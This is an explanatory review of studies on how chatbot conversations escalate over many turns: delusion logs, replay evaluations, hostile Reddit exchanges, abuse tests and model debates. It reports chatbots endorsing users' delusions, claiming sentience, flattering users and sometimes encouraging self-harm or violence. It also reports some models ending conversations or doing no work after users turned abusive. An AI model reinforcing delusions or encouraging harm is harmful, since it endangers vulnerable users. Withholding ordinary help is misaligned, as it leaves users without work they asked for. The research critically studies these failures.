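Dohnány and colleagues tested their idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker who wondered whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. Another copy played the chatbot, and a third rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

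The researchers analyzed the ratings with time-lagged regression, which tests whether one speaker's message helps to predict the other speaker's next one. For example, after a user writes something unusually paranoid, the chatbot's next message might be paranoid simply because its previous one was, so the regression controls for the chatbot's previous message. If the user's message still improves the prediction, its coefficient differs from zero.

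In these simulations, each side's paranoia predicted more paranoia from the other. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user, and both were very unlikely to be due to chance.

But no real people took part, and GPT-4o-mini wrote and graded both sides of the conversations. The researchers also gave the chatbot instructions that ranged from reinforcing the user's paranoia to asking questions about it, so some chatbots reinforced it because they had been told to. The simulations show that the loop can occur between copies of GPT-4o-mini, but not how a person would respond.

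#### Logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the chat histories of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A Gemini model labeled the messages, and on a sample, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

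By these labels, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely than usual to express it too within the next three messages.

Messages expressing romantic interest also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot would also talk to it for longer.

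Two researchers checked every message the model had labeled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After the suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the violent messages. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. The 33.3% figure appears in more places, and the 17% figure may be a mix-up with the rate for discouraging violence.

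These percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had appeared in news stories about delusions. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Someone who discussed the same theories with the same chatbot and then lost interest would have little reason to send in their logs. Without such people for comparison, the study can't show how often these conversations go wrong, or which of the chatbot's habits make them go wrong.

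#### Who influenced whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines whether the chatbots contributed to the delusions or only repeated them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people, collected in largely the same way. They labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then built a statistical model with four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker to their own later messages.

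In this model, every delusional message gives a push along two paths, one to each speaker's later messages. The push then fades at a fixed rate, and pushes that arrive close together add up. The chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional depends on what remains of the earlier pushes:

log-odds = baseline + (remaining push from the user) + (remaining push from the chatbot itself)

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

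| Path | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded almost at once. After four turns, only about 0.2% of it would remain, compared with about a third of the effect of the chatbot's own delusional message. The chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than the users did (in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3%), so the effects of their messages had more chances to add up. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional, while the user's messages raised those odds by only about a quarter.

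A chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones because it receives the conversation so far, including its own messages, each time it writes a reply. If it has already told the user that their theory is a breakthrough, the most consistent way to continue is to build on that.

The statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the path from chatbot to user. This is evidence against the chatbots only echoing their users, but it doesn't prove that they made anyone more delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that something outside the data could affect what both the user and the chatbot wrote. For example, a user whose illness was getting worse might write more delusional messages for days, whatever the chatbot replied.

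The strength of the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones is also uncertain. A conversation about a secret theory of physics may stay delusional because the user keeps asking about the theory, even if the questions don't count as endorsing it. The grader also read the three preceding messages before labeling each one, which could make neighboring labels more alike than the messages were.

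#### Replaying the conversations with newer models

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the conversation history and keeping the user's latest message the same. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, of real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave newer models the conversation up to each user message and had GPT-5.1 grade the replies.

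Every model produced delusional content less often than the original chatbots. The original replies were delusional 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Much of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the conversations, because they picked stretches where the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same histories, its rate was only 50.3%. The drop from GPT-4o's 50.3% to GPT-5.4's 15.6% is a fairer measure of the improvement.

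Longer conversation histories made several behaviors worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual history and 41.1% of the time when 350 more messages were added before it. In another analysis, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies and lowered the rate of discouraging harm, both by about 4 percentage points. Rates of flattery and active help with harm didn't clearly change.

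That second analysis allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way earlier in the conversation. Conversation length still mattered, so the chatbot's consistency with its own messages probably isn't the whole explanation. A long conversation also contains more text from the user, and it may differ more from the short conversations that developers usually test.

The replays are limited too, because the newer models had to continue from an older chatbot's replies, which they might never have written themselves. A conversation held entirely with GPT-5.4 could go better than the replay suggests. It could also go worse, because the researchers never fed the new replies back into the conversation, so one bad answer couldn't lead to another in the replays.

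### Hostility

A conversation can become less hostile as it goes on. In the 553 conversations of the Reddit trial *Taming Toxic Talk*, the chatbots' replies typically stayed calm, and some users who began by defending their toxic comments ended by admitting that they had gone too far.

The chatbot's opening question seemed to affect hostility. The first chatbots asked people why they had written a particular comment that moderators had removed, and 29% of those conversations included hostility. Later chatbots opened with a broader question about behavior online, and the figure fell to 11%. But only 9% of people invited to talk with the later chatbots accepted, compared with 20% for the earlier ones, so the later participants may have been calmer to begin with.

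Talking to a chatbot had no measurable effect on how toxic people were on Reddit over the following month, compared with a randomly assigned control group. A typical conversation had only three messages from each side, which isn't much time to change a habit.

The trial used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in 48 five-turn conversations each. A scripted user asked for help with a harmless task, such as fixing code, then became frustrated and finally abusive.

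None of the models declared the conversation over in the first three turns. By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so in 24 of its 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four other models never did. One of those four, Claude Fable 5, always said it was still available but did some work on the task in only seven of its final replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

The main problem is that the user gets less help. The study didn't record whether any model insulted the user back, so it can't show that all eight stayed polite. The user's messages also got nastier with each turn, which makes it hard to tell whether the models were responding to the whole history or only to the latest insult.

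Users can become more hostile as a conversation goes on. In the 2023 logs that Zeng and colleagues studied, insults and threats became more common later in a session, while attempts to override the model's rules tended to appear in the first message. This may be because some users lose their temper when the model keeps getting things wrong, while others arrive planning to misuse it.

#### Arguments between models

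*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,110 16-turn debates between pairs of models. The researchers told each model that the other had called it a derogatory name in Bangla. Human annotators then used a 0-to-5 scale to score how far the language escalated over the whole debate, rather than from a single prompt to its reply.

The average score was only 1.04, and nearly every debate ended with one side backing down. But four of the slurs led to the maximum score of 5 in every debate that began with them. Those debates were about 8% of the total but accounted for more than a third of all the escalation. Many of them turned into repeated moralizing or refusals, so a score of 5 doesn't necessarily mean that the models were trading abuse.

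In 0.68% of the debates, a model introduced a slur that nobody had supplied. Of these 57 new slurs, 43 came from debates that began with three fairly mild words. Debates with new slurs tended to have low escalation scores, so a company that tracked only the overall tone would have missed them.

Models may be much quicker than people to apologize and make peace. The model playing the accused backed down first in 86.7% of the debates, and the model playing the victim in only 12.8%. An angry person might not accept the apology, so the low average doesn't show how an argument between a person and a chatbot would go.

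### Why some conversations get worse

Part of the difference comes from what users want. The goal of HarmAmp's simulated users was a finished product, and every useful answer brought them closer to it. Many people in the delusion logs seem to have wanted agreement or affection, which a chatbot can supply for as long as they keep writing. Some of the hostile Reddit users apparently wanted a reaction, and left when they didn't get one.

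It also matters whether each message looks harmless by itself. A model can easily recognize an insult and respond to it without remembering earlier messages. But a question that forms part of a malicious project may look like ordinary work, and the first messages in a delusional conversation can be just as innocent. Mehta and colleagues note that some of the conversations seemed to begin as fiction or role-play. A model that judges only the latest message has little reason to stop in either case.

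The third difference is what the model has already written. If the model keeps its replies consistent with earlier ones, one bad answer can affect many later ones. The same tendency could help in a hostile conversation, because a chatbot that answered the first few insults calmly would be more likely to answer later ones calmly too. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would help explain why Grok, which was instructed to match the tone of the posts it answered, behaved so differently from the Reddit chatbots.

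These three explanations overlap, and none of the studies separates them. Researchers could isolate the third by keeping a user's messages the same, replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with more careful ones, and measuring how much the next reply improves. Developers could also test whether a model can recover after a bad answer, for example whether it will tell the user plainly that what it said ten messages ago was wrong.
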